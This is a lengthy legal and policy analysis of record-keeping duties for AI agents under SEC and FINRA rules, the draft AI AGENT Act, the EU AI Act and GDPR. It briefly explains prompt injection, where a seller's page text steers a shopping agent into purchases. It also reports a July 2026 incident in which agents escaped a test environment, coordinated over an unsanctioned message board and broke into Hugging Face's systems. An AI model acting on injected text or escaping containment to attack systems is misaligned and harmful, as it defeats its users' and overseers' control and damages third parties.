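The complaint about strict liability is only partly right, because the SEC also charged the firms in the 2022 cases with failing to supervise their staff reasonably, which is a finding of fault. The case over the archive vendor's deletion is much closer to strict liability. The SEC asked for $4 million in that case, about 3% of what the same firm had paid over its employees' texts.

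SIFMA wants a safe harbour, a guarantee that a firm won't be liable if it has reasonable policies and procedures. But JPMorgan had a policy banning business messages on unapproved apps, and some of the supervisors responsible for enforcing it ignored it. A safe harbour would therefore have to depend on whether the firm enforced its policy, for example by checking phones and disciplining senior people.

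SIFMA would also limit the duty to messages with clients that are substantively about investment advice or transactions. Firms would no longer have to archive emojis and lunch plans. But in the Banc of America investigation, the SEC suspected the firm of trading ahead of its own research, and the best evidence of that would be messages between colleagues. Excluding all internal messages would deprive examiners of too much evidence. A clear list of trivial messages that firms can discard would remove most of the same burden.

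### Where reform stands

The SEC has become more sympathetic to the industry, but it hasn't yet changed the rules. Its two overdue record-keeping proposals would draw on lessons from the messaging cases, according to ThinkAdvisor. After issuing them, the SEC will have to consider public comments before adopting a final rule. Atkins has told the House Financial Services Committee that he wants more uniform retention standards across the industry, according to Rietig, writing for the law firm Reed Smith.

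The CFTC's fines have also fallen. Steptoe, another law firm, compares two cases against introducing brokers, which take customers' orders for derivatives. One paid $2 million under the previous administration, about four times what a BNY Mellon company paid in 2025 under Acting Chairman Caroline Pham.

FINRA has changed less than the SEC. In *The SEC Changed Focus, FINRA Has Not*, Sullivan (2026) warns brokerages that one weak part of the process can undermine their wider supervision. FINRA plans to ask the SEC to let firms deliver documents to investors electronically by default, so it isn't opposed to modernisation. But it examines brokerages itself and enforces its own rules, so it could still fine a brokerage that stopped keeping messages because the SEC had lost interest.

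### Lessons for AI agents

The penalties made firms build better systems, or at least promise to. The firms in the 2002 cases had to confirm that they had a system for keeping e-mail, and those in the 2022 cases had to hire consultants to review how they handled personal phones. But four of the first five firms were penalized again after their employees moved to a different kind of message.

AI agents also keep gaining new ways to act, and a new feature may be released before it is logged, as happened when Anthropic added its agents to the Compliance API after its chats. If an operator lets its agent make phone calls, a rule that lists chats and web pages will miss the calls. A better rule would cover anything the agent does for the owner and bar the operator from releasing a new feature until the log includes it.

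Large fines also depend on regulators having the time and will to investigate. The SEC had both in 2022 but was much less willing by 2025. It found many of the gaps because it was already investigating the firms for something else and had examiners and the right to demand records. No agency inspects the operators of shopping agents in that way, so their missing logs could go unnoticed for years.

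For owners, the customer funds of 2007 and 2013 are a more useful precedent than the much larger fines, which didn't directly help customers. FINRA set up both funds because customers had needed records for their own disputes and hadn't received them. The payments were standard, so customers didn't have to prove what the missing e-mails would have shown. A shopper who would never sue over a shirt might well claim a fixed sum from an operator that failed to produce a log. The sum could be far below $3,000, since an operator with millions of customers would have to take even $100 per missing log seriously.

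## Are an AI agent's prompts and steps records that a financial firm must keep?

Brokerages already use AI agents and must follow detailed record-keeping rules. A quarter of the firms FINRA oversees have told it they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). Under the SEC's Rule 17a-4, these firms must keep communications about their "business as such" for three years. Neither the SEC nor FINRA has decided whether that includes an employee's prompts to an AI system and its responses.

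### A search or a message to a colleague?

In a June 2026 analysis for *Business Law Today*, Diamond and Sheridan imagine a compliance officer who uses a personal ChatGPT account to draft a procedure for reviewing employees' own securities trades. The firm adopts the final version that ChatGPT produces after several exchanges. The procedure lacks some key elements, and FINRA asks who wrote it. The officer admits using ChatGPT but has kept none of the prompts or responses. FINRA then accuses the firm of failing to keep records and failing to supervise the officer.

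The firm would still have the procedure, because brokerages must keep their compliance manuals, but it wouldn't have the evidence of how the gaps got in. The prompts might show that the officer asked for a one-page summary, or that ChatGPT suggested a necessary step and the officer cut it. Saurack (2026), in *AI and Broker-Dealer Compliance*, compares prompts with internet searches, which firms haven't had to treat as records, and with internal messages, which they have had to keep. An officer who researched the procedure on Google could have discarded the searches, but one who e-mailed a colleague for a draft would have had to keep the e-mail.

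The argument for treating a prompt like a search is that it is a command to software, not a communication with another person. Firms don't keep the instructions an employee gives a spreadsheet. The SEC's 2001 test, which looks at a message's content and audience, slightly supports this view because a prompt usually has no human audience.

Diamond and Sheridan list two other, weaker arguments against keeping prompts. The first is that drafting a compliance procedure isn't the firm's "business as such", but the court in the Arete case rejected a similar argument about text messages. The second is that the rule covers communications "including inter-office memoranda", so those memoranda are the only one-sided communications that count. But "including" normally introduces examples, not a complete list.

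On the other side, Diamond and Sheridan suggest that a prompt is an indirect message to the AI company's employees, who may review it. They cite United States v. Heppner, a February 2026 case in which a federal court in New York rejected a claim of attorney-client privilege over documents from a generative AI system. This argument is too broad, because it would also make a search query an indirect message to the search company's employees.

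Their best argument for keeping the exchange with ChatGPT is that doing so serves the rule's purpose. The exchange would show an examiner what the firm intended and how carefully it worked, and without it, staff could hide their shortcuts. But usefulness to an examiner can't be the only test, because recordings of phone calls would be useful too, and SIFMA points out that the original communications rules deliberately left out oral conversations.

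Which comparison fits depends on the prompt. A question about when a bond trade settles is much like a search, while an hour spent drafting a policy is more like working with a colleague. Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026), in *AI compliance*, a podcast from the law firm Reed Smith, suggest looking at how the firm uses the output. A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be a record, but output that shows how the firm carried out a compliance process may be one. The officer's exchange is hard to classify even by this test, because it produced a draft of a compliance document.

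Even if the firm showed that it had broken no record-keeping rule, it could still be found in breach of FINRA's Rule 3110, which separately requires a reasonable system of supervision. A firm that didn't know its procedures came from an employee's private chatbot would struggle to show that it had such a system. Because the employee used a personal account, the firm also couldn't have kept the exchange even if it had wanted to. Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) therefore advises firms to consider giving staff approved AI tools, so that they have less reason to use their own.

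### When the AI agent acts

The comparison with a search engine stops working once the system can place orders and write to clients. Suppose a client e-mails a brokerage to say that she needs $20,000 for a house deposit by Friday, and the brokerage's AI agent handles the request. Under the current rules, the position is roughly this:

| Step | Must the firm keep a record? |
|---|---|
| The client's e-mail arrives | Yes, as a communication the firm received |
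| The agent looks up her holdings and current prices | Probably not, because this resembles a database query |
| The agent writes reasoning text about which fund to sell | Unsettled |
| The agent asks an employee to approve the sale, and the employee agrees | Probably, as an internal communication |
| The agent places the order | Yes, in an order memorandum |
| The agent tells the client that the money is coming | Yes, as a communication the firm sent |

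The rule on order memoranda has no exception for software. Diamond and Sheridan quote FINRA's guidance that firms are responsible for their messages to the public "regardless of whether they are generated by a human or AI technology". Diana and colleagues think a firm would struggle to argue that it needn't keep a client's exchange with its chatbot. They are much less sure what a firm must keep when employees use chatbots and agents internally.

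Naming the person who entered the order is difficult if the agent uses an employee's account. According to Saurack, BNY has avoided this problem by giving each of its 134 "digital employees" its own login and a human manager.

Reasoning text is the hardest item to classify. The rule on communications covers what a firm sends and receives, and a model's reasoning may not be sent to anyone. A human broker who sells one fund instead of another doesn't have to write down every thought, and the order memorandum has no field for the reason. But if the agent passes its reasoning to an employee, or perhaps to a second agent that acts on it, the text starts to resemble an internal memorandum.

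The result of an agent's look-up may be the most useful record of its steps, yet it is the one a firm is least likely to have to keep. If the agent sold the wrong fund because it read last month's balance, the look-up result would prove it, while the reasoning text might not.

The answer also depends on the agent's job. Ruppert's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* lists agents that brokerages are beginning to explore, including ones that write software, execute trades and watch for insider trading. When a surveillance agent closes an alert about a suspicious trade, its steps are the firm's review of that trade. If the firm keeps only the word "closed", an examiner can't tell whether the agent checked anything. The case for treating those steps as records is much stronger than for the steps of an agent that fixes bugs in the firm's website.

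SIFMA wants the SEC to exclude everything that goes into or comes out of an AI tool from the rule on communications, because these aren't messages between people. Its concern about volume is reasonable. SIFMA (2026) reports that investment advisers keep between about 96,000 and 1 million communications a day, and that one handles around 8 million e-mails. Firms keep low-value messages because deleting them seems riskier. If every look-up by every agent counted as a communication, the archives would grow enormously, and examiners would have more to search through.

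But SIFMA's draft excludes too much. It covers messages between a brokerage's registered staff and customers who are "natural persons", or those customers' "natural person agents". Read literally, it might not cover a message that the firm's AI agent wrote and sent to a client without an employee involved, or one that the client's own AI agent sent to the firm. The firm would still need an order memorandum for any trade, but might be free to delete the conversation that led to the trade. The SEC could exclude employees' routine prompts without excluding messages to and from clients.

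### What FINRA has said, and what lawyers infer from it

FINRA's public statements on AI have so far been reminders and suggestions. In Regulatory Notice 24-09, issued in 2024, FINRA reminded firms that they have regulatory obligations when they use generative AI and large language models. It first discussed the risks of AI agents in its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025. In that report, FINRA (2025) warned that agents may exceed the authority a user gave or meant to give them, and that complicated, multi-step reasoning can make outcomes "difficult to trace or explain".

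FINRA wrote in a report that a firm's monitoring of generative AI "may include storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting", and tracking which model version it used and when. It added that firms developing agents may wish to consider "how to track agent actions and decisions". FINRA stated that the report creates no new requirements and that readers shouldn't infer any. In January 2026, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, attached a similar disclaimer to the observations on agents and invited firms to discuss their plans with FINRA.

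FINRA's report for 2027, published on December 7, 2026, seems to be more specific. According to Almazora, FINRA wrote that agents working with little or no human checking bring risks that "may be compounded by limited auditability". Almazora also lists practices FINRA suggested, including detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to systems for trading, payments or changing accounts. A brokerage that followed the last suggestion couldn't let an agent sell the client's fund. These are still suggestions, but if a firm let agents trade without detailed logs, an examiner could reasonably ask why the firm thought its supervision was adequate.

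Lawyers often describe FINRA's position more firmly than FINRA does. DLA Piper (2025) reads FINRA's report for 2026 as saying that FINRA "expects at least some level of human oversight" or modified quality testing, but FINRA listed human review among the things that monitoring "may include". Saurack advises firms to treat AI interactions tied to customer information as records by default and to keep audit trails for any AI they use in supervision. No SEC or FINRA rule specifically requires either practice, though both may be sensible.

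The lawyers are cautious partly because the SEC has fined firms for missing messages. Diamond and Sheridan think the SEC's current leadership is unlikely to impose large penalties over AI prompts. But if a firm must keep a message from December 2026, it must do so until December 2029, almost a year after the next president takes office. The SEC might have narrowed the rule by then. According to Sidley, it plans a proposal on "business as such" that it labels "deregulatory". But Gibson Dunn warns that some people at the agency may resist SIFMA's ideas, because the SEC updated Rule 17a-4 only in 2022.

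According to Diana and colleagues, some firms have compromised by leaving exchanges with Microsoft's Copilot assistant in their ordinary Microsoft 365 systems but keeping them for longer than usual. If a regulator later decides that the exchanges were records, the firm will at least have them, though it might still have broken the rules on storage format.

### What the firm needs from the operator

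When a brokerage uses a hosted AI agent, it can keep only the records the operator makes available. FINRA doesn't prescribe contract terms for AI agents, but its examiners have found firms that never checked whether outside companies could meet the record-keeping rules, or whether their contracts with those companies complied. The brokerage should settle four matters before the agent accesses a client's account.

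Above all, the brokerage needs to be able to export the agent's messages and tool calls in full, with an identifier that connects each run to the client's account and the order. By default, Anthropic's transcript leaves out images and shortens long results, so it might omit the screen on which the agent misread a price.

The brokerage also needs the records to last for the full retention period, whether the operator keeps them or the brokerage copies them in time. The contract should cover what happens when it ends. FINRA lists procedures to "return or destroy" a firm's data at that point as good practice, but for required records, the operator should return everything and the brokerage should check the copy before anyone deletes the original.

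Examiners can require a firm to produce records promptly, so the operator should promise to help provide them within a fixed time, including after the contract ends. FINRA suggests that firms test this by acting as an examiner and asking the outside company for records. A brokerage can then learn before a real examination if the operator takes, say, three weeks to find them.

Lastly, a clause should require the operator to tell the firm when the model changes. FINRA's reports for 2026 and 2027 don't seem to require this, but a firm can't track which model version it used if nobody tells it. Suppose the operator replaces the model on March 14 and the agent begins to misread clients' requests the next day. If the brokerage knows the date of the change, it knows which orders to review; otherwise, staff might spend weeks looking for a fault in their own instructions. Advance notice would be better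 still, because the brokerage could test the new model before clients depended on it. The clause should also cover changes to the operator's system prompt, which can alter the agent's behaviour just as much.

An operator that rents its model from another company can't promise the financial firm much unless that company makes similar promises to the operator. FINRA advises firms to assess such "fourth-party" vendors, meaning their suppliers' suppliers, if those vendors handle the firm's data.

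Keeping more records also puts more client data at risk of theft. Saurack explains that under Regulation S-P, the SEC's privacy rule, a firm must tell customers within 30 days of discovering unauthorised access to their data, even if the breach happened at a vendor. The operator therefore has to report a breach to the brokerage quickly. Saurack also advises firms to make sure vendors don't train models on client data.

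### Might the operator have to file an undertaking?

An operator that holds the only log might have to file the third-party undertaking, a written promise to give the SEC access to a brokerage's records. That depends on whether the log contains records the brokerage must keep. A log with the only copy of an agent's messages to clients almost certainly does, but nobody has decided whether look-ups and reasoning text are required records.

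Neither the SEC nor FINRA appears to have said how the rule applies to AI operators. A brokerage can reduce the risk by copying the full log into its own archive, since the operator would then hold only a duplicate. But the rule covers records an outside company "prepared" as well as those it maintains, and the operator's software would still have prepared the original.

SIFMA argues that the SEC has rarely, if ever, used an undertaking to obtain a brokerage's documents. It also says cloud companies refuse to sign undertakings because they designed their systems so they can't read customers' files. That reason is less convincing from an AI operator, whose systems normally have to process the client's request in readable form to act on it. If an operator still refused to sign, the brokerage would have to give up the service or accept a contract that may not fully comply with the rule.

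## What do AI laws, bills and official guidance require operators and owners to log?

The brokerage rules cover an AI agent only when it does a brokerage's work, so they don't help the shopper with the unwanted shirt. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill that Congress hasn't passed, would require agents to keep records for their users. The European Union's AI Act will require companies to keep the logs of certain high-risk systems for at least six months, but the EU has postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest.

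### What the AI AGENT Act would require

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, released a discussion draft of the AI AGENT Act on June 29, 2026 and introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21. It is mainly a competition measure that would let people use an AI agent of their choice on any online platform with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. In exchange, the agent would owe its user "fiduciary-like legal obligations", according to the *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section* from Warner's office.

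The draft and the introduced bill, S. 5051, appear to be very similar. The official record, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), gives the introduced bill the same official title and length as the draft, 25 pages. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, lists "real-time auditable records" among the introduced bill's duties, so the bill probably still includes the draft's record-keeping duty.

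The June draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) would require a "custodial user agent", software that a user authorises to deal with a large platform, to keep real-time records of the actions it takes for the user. The agent would have to show the user these records on request, except for any the user has told it to delete. The "custodial user agent provider", normally the operator, would have to take reasonable measures to make sure the agent complies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would register providers and enforce the rules. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 180 days to identify or write technical standards, including some for auditable records.

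"Real-time" refers to when records are created, so an operator couldn't wait for a complaint and then ask the model what it had done. The duty to disclose is also clear, at least towards the user, and it doesn't depend on the user's subscription, as access to OpenAI's compliance logs does.

The draft would also stop operators from removing the duty to account in their standard terms, which agency law lets them do. Under the draft, no contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" can waive or limit the agent's duties. A shopper who clicked "accept" without reading the terms could still demand the record of the order.

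The exception for deletion could weaken this protection. An operator might include a sign-up term in which every user directs it to delete all records after 30 days. The ban on waivers should invalidate that clause, but the draft doesn't define what counts as a direction to delete. It also leaves open whether a shopper who deletes a chat has also told the agent to delete its action log.

Another clause bars the agent from retaining user data for advertising, profiling or any "other secondary commercial purpose". The clause probably doesn't prohibit an operator from keeping old logs to defend itself against lawsuits, since the same subsection requires records, but a cautious operator could use it as a reason to delete logs early.

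### What the record would contain, and for how long

The draft doesn't list what the log must contain. "Actions taken on the user's behalf" could mean a single line stating that the agent bought a shirt for $28 at 14:02, or an entry for every page it opened. Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than expected. A record of the booking would include the hotel and the price, but not necessarily the instruction or the cheaper hotels the agent had seen, which are needed to judge whether the choice was reasonable.

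Prompt injection causes a similar difficulty. In this attack, someone places text on a web page or in a message, and the model mistakes it for an instruction. If a dishonest seller uses it to make an agent buy something, the order looks exactly like one the agent placed because it misunderstood its owner. The text of the seller's page would show which had happened, but reading a page may not count as an "action".

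The record may also omit payments to the operator. Warner's office suggests that operators could earn commissions on sales through affiliate links, provided they don't put their own interests before the user's. To check whether an operator had done so, the user would need to know about any commission it received and what else the agent could have bought. A brokerage's order memorandum is a much better model for such a record than the phrase "actions taken".

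The draft also sets no retention period. An operator could argue that "maintain" means 30 days, and an owner that it means three years. Regulations could fill this gap. Congress didn't set the periods for brokerages either, but left them to the SEC. The AI AGENT Act would give the FTC a year to write regulations, in coordination with the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and two banking regulators. The FTC could require operators to log the instruction, the tool calls and the outcome, and to keep those records for as long as a customer can dispute a charge.

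But the draft doesn't require the FTC to go into that much detail. The duties would take effect a year after enactment even if the regulations were late, so operators might have to comply before knowing what to keep. Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, also doubts that the FTC is independent enough for the role. In Trump v. Slaughter (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire the commissioners of independent agencies. A law that depends on the FTC for its content and enforcement could therefore change a good deal from one administration to the next, as the SEC's interest in text messages did.

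Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, also objects that models can't yet reliably explain their reasoning. She reads the draft as requiring reliable records of both what an agent did and why. She is right about the explanations, but the draft requires records only of actions, which operators can already keep. A rule limited to actions, inputs and results would therefore be feasible now.

Her objection is stronger when many agents work together, because it can be hard to trace a bad outcome to the agent responsible. An incident in July 2026 suggests that investigators can make some progress if the messages survive. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages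 and files through an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 had carried out the attack. But METR was investigating a major security breach, and nobody would investigate a problem with a shirt so thoroughly.

### Who answers for a missing record?

The draft places the record-keeping duty on the agent, although a program cannot be fined. The operator only has to take reasonable measures. An agent's violations count against the operator when they form "a pattern or practice". So if an otherwise reliable agent fails to record one purchase, the operator may not have broken any rule.

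The rules for brokerages are much stricter. J.P. Morgan Securities was fined after its archive vendor made a mistake. An operator that lost its logs the same way might argue that it had chosen a good storage company, tested the system and obtained written assurances, which all sound like reasonable measures.

The draft isn't entirely consistent about whether a single violation is enough to remove an operator from the FTC's register. One provision requires the FTC to set up removal procedures for operators whose agent "has violated" the duties, which could mean once. Another refers to a pattern, and Warner's office describes removal as a response to "repeat violations". The stricter reading would be harsh, since one missing log entry could shut down an agent that millions of people use.

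Fines could still be large, because the FTC must treat each affected user as a separate violation when setting them. The maximum civil penalty for breaking an FTC rule of this kind was $53,088 per violation in 2025, so a logging failure that affected 1,000 users could in theory cost an operator $53 million. The FTC is unlikely to seek the maximum for an accident, but the possible fine is a much more serious threat to an operator than having to refund a few subscriptions.

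The FTC could recognise independent bodies that set standards for agents, certify operators and periodically check whether they meet the standards. A certified operator would get a rebuttable presumption of compliance, meaning that it counts as compliant until someone proves otherwise. This is close to the reverse of trust law, in which courts resolve doubts against the person who failed to keep the records. An owner with no log would have to show that a certified operator hadn't kept one properly, and the operator would hold most of the evidence. A better version would suspend the presumption whenever the operator failed to produce a record that the user had requested.

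Owners could complain to the FTC, but the draft AI AGENT Act gives them no right to sue. The omission seems deliberate, because another bill in the same package, on AI-generated sexual abuse material, does create a private right of action (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda*, 2026). The Act would override state law only where the two conflict, so an owner could still bring a claim under state agency law and cite the federal duty as evidence of what a careful operator does.

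### What the shop would get

Under the draft bill, a shop or bank has no right to the log, but it would get information about the agent's permission before the transaction. NIST's standards would cover credentials that carry limits on what the agent may do, and would let a platform learn immediately that a user has withdrawn permission. The bill also defines a custodial user agent as one that the user has authorised in a "transparent, documented, scope-limited, and revocable manner", which comes close to requiring a record of the agent's authority.

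If the shopper had given the agent a credential for searching only, the shop's computer could have refused the order for the shirt, and there would have been no dispute. The credential would serve the same purpose as a trustee's certification of trust. But people will often authorise an agent to shop in general and then add a limit for one task, such as "under $30" or "don't buy yet". Unless the agent issues a new credential for each task, those limits appear only in the chat.

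Smaller shops would gain very little. The duty to accept agents' credentials applies only to platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. Only users, large platforms and agents can use the complaint procedure, so a bookshop that received 200 mistaken orders from an agent could not formally complain under the Act.

Davis Wright Tremaine observes that the bill doesn't allocate losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and operators when an agent with valid credentials exceeds its instructions. It also doesn't settle when an agent's act legally binds the user. The draft leaves part of the problem to a working group of federal agencies, which would propose ways to prevent harm from agents' "fraud, misuse, or genuine mistake". The group's task covers harm to businesses and the government but doesn't mention consumers.

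Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, promoted a planned bill at a September 30 hearing that would make technology companies liable for attacks by AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). A law limited to attacks would leave ordinary mistakes, such as an agent ordering the wrong shirt, to contract and agency law. Those disputes would depend on records whose contents the AI AGENT Act doesn't specify.

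### Agents that use the owner's browser

The bill assumes that agents will reach a platform through a special interface, and an operator must register with the FTC before its agent can use that interface. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill doesn't address agents that operate the website as if they were the user, such as the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser.

After the Ninth Circuit's August ruling in Perplexity's favour, operators of such agents have less reason to register. Whether they would still owe the user records is arguable. The definition of a custodial user agent doesn't mention the interface, so it could cover any agent that a user expressly authorises to deal with a large platform. But an agent that never uses the interface doesn't need to register, so its operator may have no registration to lose. The FTC could fine the operator, but would have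 to find it first. The bill should state that the record-keeping duty applies however the agent connects.

The bill does not cover an agent that never uses a large platform. If an agent is covered, the duty seems to extend to everything it does for the user, including messages, payments and purchases from small shops. For example, if an agent used a large e-mail service to send the letter that ended an office lease, the operator would have to record that the agent had sent it. The duty is broader than a trustee's annual reporting, which could omit the letter.

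### When the owner is also the provider

The draft's definition of a provider includes a user who runs an agent "on the user's own behalf". Someone running an agent on a laptop would therefore have to register with the FTC before the agent could use a large platform's interface. Even if the FTC accepted a self-declaration, it or a certification body would have to evaluate the registration within 180 days. If 100,000 hobbyists registered, that would mean 100,000 evaluations with very little benefit to anyone.

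The record-keeping duty makes even less sense for this group. The owner would have to take reasonable measures to ensure that the agent kept records for the owner, who could then tell the agent to delete them. Nobody else could request the records under the Act. Only the shop and the regulator might want them, and the shop has no right to see them.

Registration might still help the platform know whom to contact when an agent misbehaves, but a short declaration of identity would do that without making an individual responsible for the full set of duties. The company that supplies the agent software might also be a provider, since the definition covers anyone who "operates or offers" an agent. The company can't keep a log on someone else's laptop, but it can release the software with logging switched on, which is probably all the Act should require in this case.

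The draft gives the "user" a right to the agent's records but never defines the word. If a brokerage uses a hosted agent and counts as the user, the operator must show the brokerage the records, but the brokerage's clients can't demand them from the operator. The clients would have to rely on the brokerage's own duties, most of which are to regulators.

### The bill after the elections

S. 5051 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation with Warner as its only listed sponsor. If Congress doesn't pass it before January 3, 2027, it will lapse and a senator would have to reintroduce it. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, which improves the prospects of a new version, though it would still need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A new version could also conveniently add a retention period and a list of what the logs must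 contain.

### The EU AI Act and its six months

The EU has already enacted its logging rules, but they cover fewer agents. The AI Act's logging duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. Most of these are systems for sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as screening job applicants, marking exams and assessing whether someone can have a loan. Others are safety components in regulated products, such as machinery. The list doesn't include buying shirts or trading shares for a client.

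Article 12 of the Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, and to helping the provider monitor it after sale and the deployer monitor how it operates. The article sets a detailed minimum list of what to log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. The list includes the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who checked the result.

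These purposes concern product safety. A log could satisfy Article 12 by showing that an agent rejected a job applicant at 10:15 and that the system was working normally, even if it omitted the recruiter's instruction. If the recruiter and the operator later disagreed about who had set the hiring criteria, the log might not help either of them.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers, again only for logs they control. Financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance keep the logs with the other documents that financial law already requires. Breaches can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller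 firms.

Six months is much shorter than the three years for which a US brokerage must keep an order memorandum. An applicant who learned eight months after being rejected that others had received the same unexplained refusal could find that both companies had lawfully deleted the log. The words "suited to the system's purpose" may require companies to keep the log longer in such a case, but a company that wants to save on storage will read them as allowing deletion after six months.

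These duties start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. They were originally due to start in August 2026 and August 2027, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them.

### Who is the provider and who is the deployer?

The provider, under the AI Act, is the person or company that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. The Act excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional activities from the definition of a deployer, and for that reason a consumer who owns an agent usually has no duty to keep anything. The roles in the main set-ups are as follows:

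| Set-up | Provider | Deployer | Who must keep logs if the use is high-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consumer uses a hosted agent privately | The operator | Not the consumer | The operator |
| A bank uses a hosted agent, sold for the purpose, to assess loan applicants | The operator | The bank | Both, each for the logs it controls |
| A firm builds an agent on rented infrastructure and offers it under its own name | The firm | Any client that uses it for business | The firm, and those clients for any logs they control |
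| A person runs an agent privately on a laptop | Whoever released the agent | Not the owner | Usually nobody, because the provider doesn't control the logs |

The AI Act's limit to logs under a deployer's control is sensible, since a bank can't keep logs it never had, but it could also give a bank a reason not to ask for them. If the operator holds the full log and the bank never downloads it, the bank can say that it controls very little. Under the SEC's rules, a brokerage remains responsible for its required records wherever they are, so it has much more reason to negotiate with the operator than a deployer under the AI Act does.

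General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Suppose a firm uses an operator's office-work agent to rank job applicants. Under Article 25, a company that changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk becomes its provider. The firm would then have to ensure that the system met Article 12, although the logging software belongs to the operator. The operator, as the original provider, must normally cooperate, but it does not have to hand over documentation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. Many operators will surely put that in their terms. The firm should therefore find out what the agent records before using it for hiring, because it may be unable to get missing logging features added later.

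A developer that only supplies the model has other duties under the Act, such as technical documentation, but it doesn't have to log what each customer's agent does. For a high-risk system, the provider and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. A firm that builds on rented infrastructure could use that agreement to get notice of model changes and a copy of the session history.

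Neither Article 19 nor Article 26(6) gives the owner a right to see the logs, though the EU's new Product Liability Directive and data protection law may help the owner get access in some cases.

### Guidance from Singapore

In January 2026, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published a voluntary governance framework for AI agents. It asks organisations to limit an agent's access to tools and data in advance and to keep people accountable for what the agent does. These limits are most useful as evidence if the organisation writes them down before the agent starts work, because they then form a record of the agent's authority, which usually exists only in pieces.

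The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a document on AI safety research, addresses the division of work more directly, splitting logging among developers, deployers and whoever runs the orchestration layer, the software that passes tasks and results between models and tools. The document isn't binding, but its split fits agents better than the AI Act's two roles because tool calls pass through the orchestration layer.

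The operator of a hosted agent normally runs the orchestration layer and can record each call with its result. The model developer can record which version of the model was running, and a firm that deploys the agent can record the instructions and permissions it gave. With an agent on a laptop, the owner runs the orchestration layer and is the only person who can keep a full action log. When a brokerage's agent hands part of a task to another company's agent, there may be two orchestration layers, and neither company will have the whole sequence. Under the June draft of the AI AGENT Act, an agent couldn't pass on its authority without the user's express permission, and the agent that received it would owe the user the same duties, including record-keeping. The user could then request both logs, but would have to work out how they fit together unless the two agents had used the same task number.

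## Who may see the records, and when may they be withheld or deleted?

No US federal statute gives owners a general right to an AI agent's log, so most owners can get only what their contract with the operator lets them export. If the operator is legally the owner's agent, it may also owe the owner information. State privacy laws can also help. In California, for example, residents can ask most large companies for the specific personal information those companies have collected about them, and normally get an answer within 45 days.

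Europeans have a stronger right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 15 lets people get a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. The first copy is free, and the company normally has a month to supply it, or three months if the request is complicated. Personal data means any information relating to an identifiable person, so it should include a shopper's instructions and the tool calls the agent made for that shopper.

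Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice in 2023 make this right more useful in a dispute. In FT v DW, a German dental patient who suspected mistakes in treatment wanted the records to bring a claim. The court held that the patient didn't have to give a reason and that the dentist couldn't charge for the first copy. In Pankki S, a customer of a Finnish bank asked who had looked at his data. The court held that he could learn when and why employees had consulted it, but normally not their names. By that reasoning, an owner could probably find out when the operator's staff had read the agent's log.

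A company can withhold material if disclosing it would harm other people's rights or expose the company's own trade secrets, so an operator would probably refuse to hand over its system prompt. Only individuals have the right of access, so a firm that uses an agent needs a contract instead. An operator also cannot provide a copy of a log it has already deleted. Article 18 lets people require a company to keep data it no longer needs if they need the data for a legal claim, but they must ask before the deletion date.

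When a brokerage uses a hosted agent to serve clients, the GDPR normally treats the brokerage as the controller, which decides why and how to use the data, and the agent's operator as its processor. Clients therefore send access requests to the brokerage. Article 28 requires a contract that obliges the operator to follow the brokerage's documented instructions, help it answer these requests, and delete or return the data, as the brokerage chooses, when the service ends. If the operator uses the data for its own purposes, it becomes a controller for that use and must answer clients' access requests about it directly.

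### Regulators

A US regulator can get an agent's log most easily from a firm it already supervises, as the SEC can from a brokerage. For a shopping agent, the Federal Trade Commission could send the operator a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena, and ask a court to enforce it if the operator refused. But if the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 federal privacy law, covers the operator, the government generally needs a search warrant to get the content of messages. Civil regulators can't obtain one, so they would have to get the messages from the owner.

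Some operators reserve the right to disclose records without being ordered to. *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026), a federal judge's opinion on a defendant's use of Claude, cites a version of Anthropic's privacy policy that allowed disclosure to third parties, including "governmental regulatory authorities".

In the EU, data protection authorities can already demand any personal data they need for their work. Article 21 of the AI Act will also let regulators see the logs of high-risk systems, if they give reasons and the provider controls the logs. Article 21 takes effect at the same time as the Act's other logging rules.

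According to *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026), Canadian police can, without first asking a judge, demand that a company preserve data. They can then apply for a court order to see it. Separating the keeping of a record from the reading of it would also be useful in disputes between shoppers and shops.

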